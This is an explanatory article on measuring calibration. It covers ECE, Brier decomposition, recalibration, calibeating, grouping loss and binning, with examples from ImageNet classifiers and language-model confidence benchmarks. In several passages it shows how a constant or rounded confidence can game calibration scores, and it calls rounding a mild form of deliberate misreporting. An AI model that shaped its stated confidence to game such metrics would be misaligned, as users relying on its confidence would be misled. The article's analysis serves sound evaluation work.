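The same trick works for a classifier without changing any of its answers. The classifier still picks its top class, but its stated confidence is always its overall accuracy, which is the base rate here. Chidambaram and Ge call this mean replacement recalibration.

They tested it on a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They estimated the network's accuracy on 10,000 of the images and used that figure as its confidence on each of the other 40,000. They divided the remaining probability equally among the 999 classes the network hadn't chosen.

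For comparison, they tried three established recalibration methods. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw class scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which makes the network more or less confident without changing its top class. Histogram binning and isotonic regression replace the probabilities with frequencies learned from the calibration images, which changed the top class in some cases.

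| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score, summed over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The constant had by far the lowest ECE, 0.18%, and the same accuracy as the original network. That 0.18% is just the difference between the network's accuracy on the two sets of images. Two other calibration measures, one using bins with equal numbers of predictions and one using smoothing, also gave exactly 0.18%, because there was only one confidence level to check.

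The trick shows up in both log loss and the Brier score, but the size of the jump in log loss is a little misleading. About 1.03 of the 1.447 comes from spreading the leftover probability evenly over 999 classes, which leaves the true class with about 0.015% whenever the network is wrong. Keeping the network's own ranking of the other classes could give a much lower log loss with the same ECE. Chidambaram and Ge anticipate this kind of subtler version. The confidence would still have an AUROC of 0.5, because it would be the same for every answer.

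A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would show none of this. Accuracy depends only on the top class, which stays the same, and ECE improves, so a reader would conclude that the constant was the best method in the table. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers, each with at least 100 citations, that reported only these two numbers or close variants, including two early studies of language models. They don't think the findings are wrong, and they note that later work has confirmed many of them, but the two numbers alone weren't enough to rule out a trivial explanation.

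### Confidence that stays near the base rate

Few systems give exactly the same confidence every time, but a system can get much of the same benefit by staying close to the base rate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 study of Qwen2.5 models, gives an example. Besides its pooled comparison, the study compared three confidence signals on the same 842 questions, 28% of which the models had answered correctly.

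For the first signal, verbalized confidence, models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to probabilities. The second came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The third was agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. The last row below is calculated from the accuracy alone.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
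|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

ECE and the Brier score rank the signals in opposite orders. Agreement has about twice the ECE of verbalized confidence, but also twice the resolution, and the gain in resolution is five times as large as the loss in reliability. The researchers suggest that agreement has a higher ECE because ten samples give a coarse score that often lands near an extreme. Agreement also takes about ten times as much compute.

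Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because the researchers had first calibrated it separately for each combination of model and task. When they asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, so their raw statements were probably badly overconfident. After calibration, verbalized confidence never went above 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations.

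Calibrating each combination separately may also have inflated the signal's resolution. If a model gets 15% right on one task and 50% on another, calibration will give the two tasks different average confidences, which counts as resolution even if the signal doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either task. The researchers noticed a similar effect in the correlation between verbalized confidence and the probe, which rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after calibration, mostly because the combinations differed in difficulty.

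The matched questions also covered only ten of the study's 30 combinations, and the models were small ones from 2024, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models. But the reversal in the ranking doesn't depend on anything specific to Qwen, and could happen wherever one signal is more cautious and another more informative.

Recalibration can greatly reduce ECE without adding information. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to convert a language model's confidence score into a probability of being right. On a set of science questions, the network cut the ECE of Ministral-3-8B's stated confidence from 58.1% to 0.3%. AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks the answers by confidence, stayed at 0.695.

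The correction was still useful because users could now take the probabilities at face value, but it didn't make it any easier to distinguish the model's correct answers from its mistakes. AUROC did rise in some other cases. The largest increase was from 0.18 to 0.82, for a score based on internal activity. Reversing the order of the scores would have had almost exactly the same effect, so the score probably already contained the information, but with the wrong sign.

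### Choosing the questions

Calibration error also depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose an evaluator asks each question along with its negation, such as "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" Exactly one question in each pair resolves yes, so a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything gets an ECE of exactly zero in any sample of such pairs, without estimating the base rate.

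This can happen by accident. If a forecasting site asks for each team's chance of winning a 20-team tournament, a forecaster who says 5% for every team is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 20 wins. The Brier score of 0.0475 looks excellent only because the uncertainty is also 0.0475.

Adding negations doesn't fix the calibration of other forecasts. If events given 90% happen 70% of the time, their negations get 10% and happen 30% of the time, so the gap is still 20 points. But the average forecast and the base rate both become 50%, so anyone who only compares the averages will see no problem.

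Padding a test with easy questions is more effective. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 60 right. The evaluator then adds 900 trivial questions, which the model answers correctly with 100% confidence.

| Questions scored | ECE | Brier score | Always the base rate: Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard | 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
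| 100 hard and 900 easy | 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.97 |

The model is just as overconfident on the hard questions as before, and its confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions. Yet every measure improves, including the Brier score and AUROC, and the model now beats the constant forecaster. The scores improve because the model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, which is real information but may not be what the user needs. The evaluator has to fix the questions in advance or report the hard ones separately, because a better metric doesn't solve this problem.

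The effect can be just as large on real models. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the root-mean-square calibration error of several OpenAI models on GSM8k, a set of simple math problems, and on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | GSM8k: accuracy | Mean confidence | Error | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy | Mean confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
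| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4% | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3% | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24% | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |

The older o1 was almost always close to certain, so it looked well calibrated on easy problems and terribly calibrated on hard ones. The ranking of o1 and o3 reverses depending on the test. Neither dataset alone would show which model adjusts its confidence more sensibly to difficulty.

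A forecaster can also improve its calibration score by skipping questions. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers another 50 with 70% confidence and gets 20 right. Its ECE is 0.15. If it skips the second 50 and the evaluator scores only the questions it answered, its ECE is zero.

Declining may well have been the right choice, since a user might prefer no answer to one that is probably wrong. The problem is comparing this model's ECE with that of a model that answered everything. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) uses two quantities that help with this comparison: coverage, the share of questions answered, and selective risk, the error rate on those answers. In the example, declining half the questions cuts coverage from 100% to 50% and selective risk from 35% to 10%.

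Grimbly also shows that even honest comparisons can depend a lot on which questions are kept. In tests of seven models on school and college subjects, the models' confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in 16 African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. Matching accuracy by removing correct English answers at random would not have changed the gap. On English questions of equal difficulty, most of the gap remained, but accuracy was still lower in the African languages, so the comparison couldn't show whether the models' confidence was worse in those languages or the questions were harder for them.

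### What would a constant score on Humanity's Last Exam?

*Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 questions, is probably the best-known benchmark that publishes a calibration error. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard, the error comes from the default settings of the code for *PixMix* (2021), a paper on image classifiers.

That code calculates the root-mean-square error with adaptive bins, whose edges depend on the data. *AugMix* (2019) describes the procedure, which sorts the answers by confidence and puts 100 in each bin, so 2,500 questions give 25 bins. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) had already used bins of about 100.

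Now suppose a model with accuracy a gives a as its confidence every time. All its answers tie, so if the order of tied answers has nothing to do with whether they are right, each bin is effectively a random 100 answers. A bin's accuracy then varies around a with a variance of about a(1 − a)/100, which gives an error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{100}}.$$

In November 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The lowest calibration error of any entry was 20%, but a constant forecaster with the top entry's accuracy would get about 5%.

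The constant doesn't have to match the model's accuracy exactly, either. If it is off by d, the error becomes the square root of d² plus the chance term. A model with 54.8% accuracy that always stated 40% confidence would score about 16%, still better than every listed entry. Han and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two creators, make the same point about models with low accuracy: "simply stating lower confidence on average will lower the calibration error metric."

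They also replaced the models' stated confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100. For o3, the error was 36% with random numbers and 34% with its stated confidence, which wasn't a significant difference. For o1, random numbers cut the error from 83% to 45%.

A high calibration error is much more informative than a low one. The Brier score can't be lower than the square of the calibration error, since refinement is never negative. The third entry on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 46.4% and a calibration error of 51%, so its Brier score must have been at least about 0.26, which is worse than the 0.249 it would have scored by always stating 46.4%. For the top entry, the published numbers only narrow the Brier score down to between 0.15 and 0.40. A constant forecast would have scored 0.248, so a reader can't tell whether the entry's stated confidence was better or worse than no information.

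*Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledges that models' low accuracy is partly by design, because its creators rejected questions that leading models could answer. This filter also raises the calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, about 100 will be wrong. On a test made only of those 100 questions, the model would be 90% confident and get every answer wrong. Later models weren't used to filter the questions, but they probably find many of the same ones difficult.

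Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because a confident correct answer is then marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised flawed questions and retested eight models, but again measured only accuracy and calibration error.

In the UK government's implementation of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the grading instructions record a missing confidence as 100%, so a model can't easily avoid being scored on calibration by leaving out its confidence.

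Even the Brier score can mislead when each model is scored on its own answers. *ConfidenceBench* compares models with a baseline of 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence. Five of its 15 models did worse. But a model that got half the answers right and always stated 50% would score 0.25, which is also worse than the baseline, even though it answers twice as many questions correctly as the guesser. The guesser scores better because its answers are wrong 75% of the time, which makes their correctness easier to predict.

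A model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score and a calibration error of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this case to argue that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, the tendency to make up false answers. If the model were always right but still gave 0% confidence, its calibration error would be 100%. Measuring accuracy immediately reveals both extreme cases, but it doesn't reveal when a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

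### Does showing the spread of forecasts fix the problem?

One can reply that readers should look at a calibration error together with a histogram of the forecasts, where a constant forecaster appears as a single spike. If the forecasts are well spread out and the calibration error is low, events given 90% happen much more often than events given 10%, so the forecaster must know something about which events are likely.

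This reply is right, and it can be made exact. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts and r the root-mean-square calibration error. The observed frequencies differ from the forecasts by r in the root-mean-square sense, so they can't be much less spread out than the forecasts are. By the triangle inequality,

$$\text{resolution} \ge (s-r)^2 \quad \text{whenever } s > r.$$

The forecasts of the forecaster who said 0.8 on 20 days and 0.2 on 80 had a standard deviation of 0.24 and a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.045. Together, these figures imply a resolution of at least 0.038, and the actual resolution was 0.040. A constant forecaster's forecasts have a standard deviation of zero, so the same calculation doesn't guarantee any resolution above zero.

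A wide spread of confidence isn't enough to show that a forecast is informative. Han and colleagues found that o3's confidence on *Humanity's Last Exam* was spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.29. Its calibration error was larger, at 0.34, so the formula guarantees nothing. Their plot showed no strong relationship between accuracy and confidence.

Chidambaram and Ge recommend always plotting how often a model uses each confidence level, and criticize earlier papers for leaving this out. In their ImageNet test, an ordinary reliability diagram made histogram binning look badly calibrated at around 20% confidence, but the network almost never gave that confidence. They also draw a band around the calibration curve to show how much loss remains at each confidence level after accounting for miscalibration. For the constant forecast, the plot is a single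 point with a very wide band.

If the sample is large enough for the error to be trustworthy, a wide spread with low error proves that the forecasts contain information, but not necessarily the information a user wants. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, each answer's confidence was set to the chance of answering its question correctly, which produced an ECE of 0.01, a wide spread and an AUROC of 0.83. But right and wrong answers to the same question always got the same confidence, so the scores wouldn't help someone choose between them. When Xia and colleagues tested ten real methods on 11 language models, most of the methods had the same trouble, giving similar confidence to answers that meant different things.

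## Why does resolution matter to people who act on forecasts?

The cost-loss model, which meteorologists have used since the 1960s, describes the simplest decision someone can make using a forecast. A user can protect against an event at a cost C, or do nothing and lose L if it happens. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* applies the model to the villagers in the fable. C is the work they miss by running to help the shepherd boy, and L is the part of the flock they lose if they stay put and there is a wolf.

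Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying when p is greater than C/L. A builder who can cover fresh concrete for $100, and would otherwise lose $1,000 if it rained, should cover it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. The model is crude because it assumes that protection always works and that users care only about average costs. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, acknowledges that it has obvious limitations but uses it to study how the benefit of a forecast varies between users.

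### What are the rain forecasts worth?

The rain forecaster in the hundred-day example said 0.8 on 20 days, 14 of them wet, and 0.2 on 80 days, 16 of them wet. A user with C/L = 0.5 who follows these forecasts protects on the 20 days, which costs 10L, and loses another 16L on the 16 wet days without protection, for a total of 26L. With a constant forecast of 0.3, the same user never protects and loses 30L.

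A user with C/L = 0.75 does worse by following these forecasts than by following the constant one. Protecting on the 20 days costs 15L, and the 16 unprotected wet days bring the total to 31L, compared with 30L for the constant forecast. Rain follows a forecast of 0.8 only 70% of the time, which is too rarely to justify protection at that price, so relabelling 0.8 as 0.7 removes the harm.

| C/L | Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 | Corrected to 0.7 and 0.2 | Always 0.3 | Perfect foresight |
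|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10L | 10L | 10L | 3L |
| 0.25 | 21L | 21L | 25L | 7.5L |
| 0.5 | 26L | 26L | 30L | 15L |
| 0.75 | 31L | 30L | 30L | 22.5L |
| 0.9 | 30L | 30L | 30L | 27L |

The corrected forecasts help every user with a ratio between 0.2 and 0.7 and harm nobody. Users outside that range take the same action every day, so they gain nothing from the forecaster's ability to tell wetter days from drier ones. To help them, the forecaster would need more resolution, enough to identify some days as almost certainly wet or almost certainly dry.

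Real weather forecasts show the same pattern. ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* compares a single detailed forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions used together to estimate probabilities. For users with high or low ratios, the single forecast was no better than relying on the historical climate, while the ensemble helped a much wider range of users. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* reports that some users couldn't benefit from a single forecast even after it was converted into probabilities.

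The Brier score summarizes the benefit across users. Suppose users' ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On a day with forecast f and outcome y, users with ratios below f protect, and the rest lose L if it rains. Averaged over all users, the cost in units of L is

$$\int_0^f a\,da + (1-f)\,y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(f-y)^2 + y\right].$$

The average cost per day is therefore half the sum of the Brier score and the base rate. Over the hundred days, the forecaster's resolution of 0.040 saves the average user 2L, and the reliability term of 0.002 costs 0.1L.

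Richardson (2014) therefore describes the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, as the average value over all cost-loss ratios, and then considers users whose ratios are distributed differently. Their average value can be very different. If everyone's ratio were between 0.7 and 0.8, the forecaster's resolution would be worthless to them and only the wrong label would matter.

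### Why relabelling can't add resolution

Recalibration that gives each group of days a new label of its own leaves the groups, and so resolution, unchanged. If two groups get the same label, they merge. Suppose they hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the cases and the event happens with frequencies ȳ₁ and ȳ₂. The merged group's frequency is the weighted average of the two, and resolution falls by

$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1+w_2}\,(\bar{y}_1-\bar{y}_2)^2.$$

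The resolution lost by merging two groups is never negative. Relabelling only renames or merges groups, so it can't raise resolution. Merging the rain forecaster's two groups loses 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.040, which is all of the forecaster's resolution.

Correcting the labels, by contrast, removes miscalibration. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, point out that someone who knows a miscalibrated forecaster's record can therefore outscore the forecaster without any other information about the weather. If the rules allow only certain probabilities, such as multiples of 10%, the user picks the allowed value that scores best for each group.

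Raising resolution requires new information about individual cases. If a user knew that most of the wet days among the 80 had a west wind, splitting those 80 days by wind direction would raise resolution, but the user would then be making a new forecast.

### Ranking calibrated forecasters

Two calibrated forecasters can differ only in refinement. DeGroot and Fienberg rank forecaster A as at least as refined as forecaster B if A's forecasts and some random numbers are enough to reproduce B's record, a comparison Bröcker later extended. The least refined calibrated forecaster always predicts the base rate, and the most refined always predicts 0 or 1 and is always right.

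For calibrated forecasters, DeGroot and Fienberg describe a test that needs only the distribution of the forecasts. Let F(t) be the share of forecasts that are at most t. Then A is at least as refined as B if and only if

$$\int_0^a F_A(t)\,dt \;\ge\; \int_0^a F_B(t)\,dt \quad \text{for every } a \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

In the cost-loss model, a user with ratio a who follows a calibrated forecaster pays a minus the integral of F per day, in units of L. So A is at least as refined as B exactly when no user would pay more with A's forecasts than with B's.

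Many pairs fail this test in both directions. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating* (a coinage explained below), give an example with ten days, five of them wet. A moderate forecaster says 20% on five days and 80% on the other five. A bold forecaster says 0% on two days, 100% on two and 50% on the remaining six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but different users would prefer different forecasters:

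| C/L | Moderate forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1L | 0.8L |
| 0.5 | 3.5L | 4L |
| 0.9 | 5L | 4.8L |

Users with ratios between one third and two thirds do better with the moderate forecaster, and everyone else does better with the bold one. The bold forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.15 to 0.16, but the moderate one does slightly better on the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. When different users are better served by different forecasters, any single score ranks the forecasters by giving some users more weight than others.

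Combining forecasters can also worsen calibration without losing information. DeGroot and Fienberg consider averaging the forecasts of someone who is always right with those of someone who always gives the base rate. If the base rate of rain is 0.3, the average is 0.65 on wet days and 0.15 on dry days. Its ECE is 0.21, much worse than the zero achieved by always forecasting the base rate, but a user who read 0.65 as 1 and 0.15 as 0 would predict every day correctly.

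### Calibeating

The corrections so far use the whole record, which nobody has when making the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022) showed in *Calibeating* how to correct each forecast as it arrives, with nearly the same improvement. Their method replaces each probability with how often the event happened on previous occasions when the forecaster gave the same probability.

Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. The Brier score is 0.0625, all of it from miscalibration. If each forecast is replaced with how often it rained after that same forecast in the past, the new forecasts are 100% and 0% from the third day on, and always right. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" because the new forecasts beat the old Brier score by the old squared calibration error.

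If the forecaster uses m different probabilities over t days, their guarantee for yes-or-no events is

$$0 \;\le\; \text{corrected Brier score} - \text{original refinement} \;\le\; m\,\frac{\ln t + 1}{t}.$$

The result holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one that an adversary designed. The proof compares each group's running average with its final average. Using the running average adds at most 1/i to the squared error on the group's i-th day, so the total added error is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only logarithmically.

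The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For the rain forecaster, the bound after 100 days is 0.11, while the reliability term is only 0.002. The typical added error is smaller than this worst case but still exceeds the reliability term. If days are independent and the true chances of rain are 70% and 20%, learning the averages adds about 0.015 to the Brier score over the first 100 days. It would take more than three years of daily forecasts for the correction to make up for this error. Correcting a badly miscalibrated forecaster would help much sooner.

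The forecaster also has to reuse the same probabilities, because a forecast that never recurs has no past average. The corrected forecasts are compared only with the best fixed replacement for each probability. If it rains after 90% of the 80% forecasts one year and after 50% of them the next, the best fixed replacement is 70%, which is too low for the first year and too high for the second.

The correction can also fail someone who acts on a sharp threshold. In an example from *Proper Calibeating*, dry and wet days alternate and the original forecast never changes. The running average is exactly 50% before each dry day and slightly below 50% before each wet one. Someone who bets on rain when the forecast is at least 50%, and against it otherwise, loses every bet, while always betting the same way would win half the time. Foster and Hart prove that the simple correction works for every proper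 score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast, but the score implied by this bettor's payoffs jumps at 50%.

In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out how fast any method can approach the original forecaster's refinement. Their method runs a separate learning algorithm for each of the m different probabilities that the forecaster uses. For the Brier score and log loss, its total excess above that refinement after T rounds grows in proportion to m log T, and they confirmed that no method can guarantee a better rate. For bounded proper scores in general, which include the bettor's, a randomized version has an excess that grows with √(mKT), where K is the number of possible outcomes. For some of these scores, no method can do better.

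With several forecasters, the aim is to match the one with the best refinement. For the Brier score, Chen and colleagues do this with an excess of order log N + m log T for N forecasters, so the excess grows slowly as forecasters are added. With earlier methods, it grew much faster with either N or T.

The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated. Chen and colleagues give a method for yes-or-no events that keeps the m log T rate while holding the total squared calibration error to roughly √T. Foster and Hart's earlier method had a lower calibration error, roughly T^(1/3), but its excess Brier score also grew at that rate. Nobody knows yet whether one method can achieve the better rate on both measures.

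### Grouping loss: calibrated but wrong about individuals

Relabelling treats all cases with the same forecast alike, even when they are quite different. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Half the group might have a risk of 100% and the other half a risk of 20%. The average is still 60%, so no calibration check will show a problem.

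Suppose there are 100 such people, an untreated cancer causes a loss of L, and treating someone causes a loss of L/2. A doctor who sees only the 60% treats everyone, for a total loss of 50L. A doctor who can tell the subgroups apart treats the 50 people in one, for a loss of 25L, and misses 10 cancers in the other, for a loss of 10L, which brings the total to 35L.

Grouping loss measures this hidden variation. Let q be the true probability for a case given everything the model can observe about it, such as all the pixels in an image. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average squared difference between q and the observed frequency for cases with the same forecast. In the cancer example it is 0.4² = 0.16. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) describes it as the gap between the information available and the information used in calibration.

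Refinement then splits into two parts:

$$\text{refinement} = \text{grouping loss} + \text{average of } q(1-q).$$

The last term is irreducible, because it would remain even if the model gave every case its true probability. A model that did so would have the highest resolution possible with the same inputs, so

$$\text{highest attainable resolution} = \text{current resolution} + \text{grouping loss}.$$

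The Brier score alone doesn't show how much a model could still improve. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a score of 0.15 could come from a model with perfect probabilities on a hard problem or from a poor model on an easy one.

Nobody can observe q directly, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss. They take cases with similar forecasts and use a decision tree to divide them by the network's internal features. They then compare how often the event happens in each part, using data that wasn't used to build the tree. If a group of 70% forecasts splits into equal halves with frequencies of 60% and 80%, its grouping loss is at least 0.01, so a better model could gain at least that much resolution within the group. The researchers also correct for chance differences between the parts and for the use of bins, both of which inflate the estimate.

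In a test of 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, most had substantial grouping loss. After recalibration, one of them, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others. Recalibration left the grouping loss unchanged, as the relabelling proof implies.

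The researchers found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model they had trained on five topics showed grouping loss on five new topics but not on the familiar ones. This suggests that the problem is worse on unfamiliar data. But the method gives only a lower bound, so a low estimate doesn't rule out variation that the tree missed.

### Training for refinement first

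If recalibration can fix the labels but not the groups, it makes sense to concentrate on the groups during training. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues found in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that ordinary training often doesn't do this. Developers typically measure a model's loss on held-out data after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the lowest loss. That loss combines miscalibration and refinement, which tend to reach their lowest points after different passes, so the chosen version often minimizes neither.

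A neural network often becomes overconfident on new data because, once it classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, more extreme probabilities keep lowering the training loss. The network may still be getting better at telling classes apart, but the rising calibration error hides this, so training stops too early.

Berta and colleagues propose applying temperature scaling, the one-number correction for confidence described earlier, after each epoch and measuring the held-out loss that remains. They suggest keeping the version with the lowest corrected loss and applying the correction to it at the end. The corrected loss is an imperfect estimate of refinement, because a single number can't correct every pattern of miscalibration.

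They trained two kinds of image network ten times on each of three datasets. They also applied temperature scaling to the versions chosen in the usual way, so that the comparison differed only in when training stopped. Their method usually gave a lower log loss on new images. It also helped on most of the 65 larger datasets in a benchmark of tabular data, such as spreadsheets of customer records. Results on small or easy datasets were noisier. Stopping at the epoch with the highest accuracy, which also ignores calibration, often led to a poor log loss on the tabular data even after temperature scaling.

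A simplified model, a linear classifier with two bell-shaped classes, helps explain the results. The direction of the weights determines refinement, and their overall size determines how confident the forecasts are. Temperature scaling changes only the size, which in this model can remove miscalibration completely. Training may reach the best direction and the right size at different times.

### When calibration can't wait

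The argument for putting resolution first depends on someone recalibrating the forecasts before anyone acts on them. Until then, an informative forecast with the wrong probabilities can be worse than an uninformative one. If the rain forecaster swaps the two probabilities, a user with C/L = 0.5 who trusts them pays 54L, against 30L with the constant forecast. The forecaster who says 0.99 and 0.01 costs a user with C/L = 0.1 18L, against 10L with the constant forecast, because that user goes unprotected on 16 wet days.

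Foster and Hart show that miscalibration, measured with the score that a user's own costs define, equals the user's regret. Regret is how much less the user would have paid with the best fixed response to each forecast. Some newer calibration measures build on this idea. In the cost-loss model, regret is at most ECE times L per day if ECE is computed without merging different forecasts. ECE therefore limits the harm a user can suffer by taking forecasts at face value.

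The same reasoning applies to a language model's stated confidence. Suppose using a wrong answer costs L and checking an answer costs a tenth of that, so a user checks only answers with less than 90% confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence, and 21 of them were wrong. Using them all unchecked would cost 21L, while checking them all would cost 12.3L. The user can find this out only by checking many of the answers, which the stated confidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

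Recalibration needs known outcomes, which can be slow or expensive to get. A weather service gets a new outcome every day, but someone forecasting elections or wars may wait years for enough of them. A correction can also go out of date. Suppose the rain forecaster improves and forecasts of 0.8 now come true 80% of the time, but a user with C/L = 0.75 still reads them as 0.7 and so doesn't protect. Over 20 such days the user loses 16L, when following the uncorrected forecasts would have cost 15L.

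## How does the choice of bins change the measured error?

ECE puts an upper limit on a user's losses only when each forecast value has its own group, but most analysts merge different values into bins. Wide bins can hide real miscalibration, while narrow bins can make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.61 to 100 events, 71 of which happen, and 0.69 to another 100, 59 of which happen. Both forecasts are off by 0.10. A bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds all 200 events, with a mean forecast of 0.65 and an observed frequency of 0.65, so ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, the two groups fall into different bins and ECE is 0.10.

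Exact ECE groups only identical forecasts, while binned ECE also merges different ones. With unlimited data, binned ECE is never larger than exact ECE. To see why, let r(f) be the frequency of the event after a forecast of f, minus f itself. The gap in a bin B is the average of r(f) over its cases, and the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[r(f)\mid f\in B]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|r(f)|\;\big|\; f\in B\,\bigr].$$

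If we weight both sides by the bin's share of cases and add up the bins, the left side becomes binned ECE and the right side becomes exact ECE. The two are equal only if no bin contains both forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low. By the same argument, splitting a bin can raise binned ECE but never lower it.

Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that for any set of bins, there are cases where the binned calibration error is zero but the true root-mean-square calibration error is at least 0.49.

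They also looked for hidden error in VGG16, an image classifier that got 64.3% of ImageNet pictures right. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to set the bins, and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the root-mean-square error was about 0.02. Using more bins, they estimated that the true error was at least twice that. Noise rises with the number of bins, so chance may explain part of the increase.

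Cancellation can hide information too. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 450 answers at 52% confidence, all wrong, and 550 at 58%, all right. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall in the same bin and their errors nearly cancel, so ECE is 0.003, while exact ECE is 0.465. Confidence perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but only the within-bin terms of the Brier decomposition would show this separation.

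### Errors that come from chance

Chance inflates ECE just as it inflates the reliability term. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster says p in n cases, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). For a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the center is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected gap is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar{y}-p| \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

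In a bin of 100 calibrated forecasts of 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.04 between the forecast and the observed frequency. If N cases are split equally among M bins, each bin has N/M cases, so this noise grows in proportion to √(M/N). With 1,000 calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, ten bins give an ECE of about 0.03 and a hundred bins give about 0.10.

Using fewer distinct probabilities reduces this noise. Suppose a calibrated forecaster uses ten probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.95, about equally often over 1,000 cases. The forecaster could replace every probability below 0.5 with 0.25 and every probability above 0.5 with 0.75, or say 0.5 every time. All three sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

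| Probabilities used | Expected ECE from noise | True resolution | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.032 | 0.0825 | 0.1675 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.25 |

ECE ranks the three in the reverse of the correct order. A forecaster who knows this has a reason to round their probabilities, which is a mild form of deliberate misreporting.

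Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect of noise in realistic conditions. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted one curve to the distribution of confidence and another to the accuracy at each level of confidence. They then generated artificial data from these curves so they could compare the measured error with the known true error. The usual 15 equal-width bins overstated the error most when the model was perfectly calibrated.

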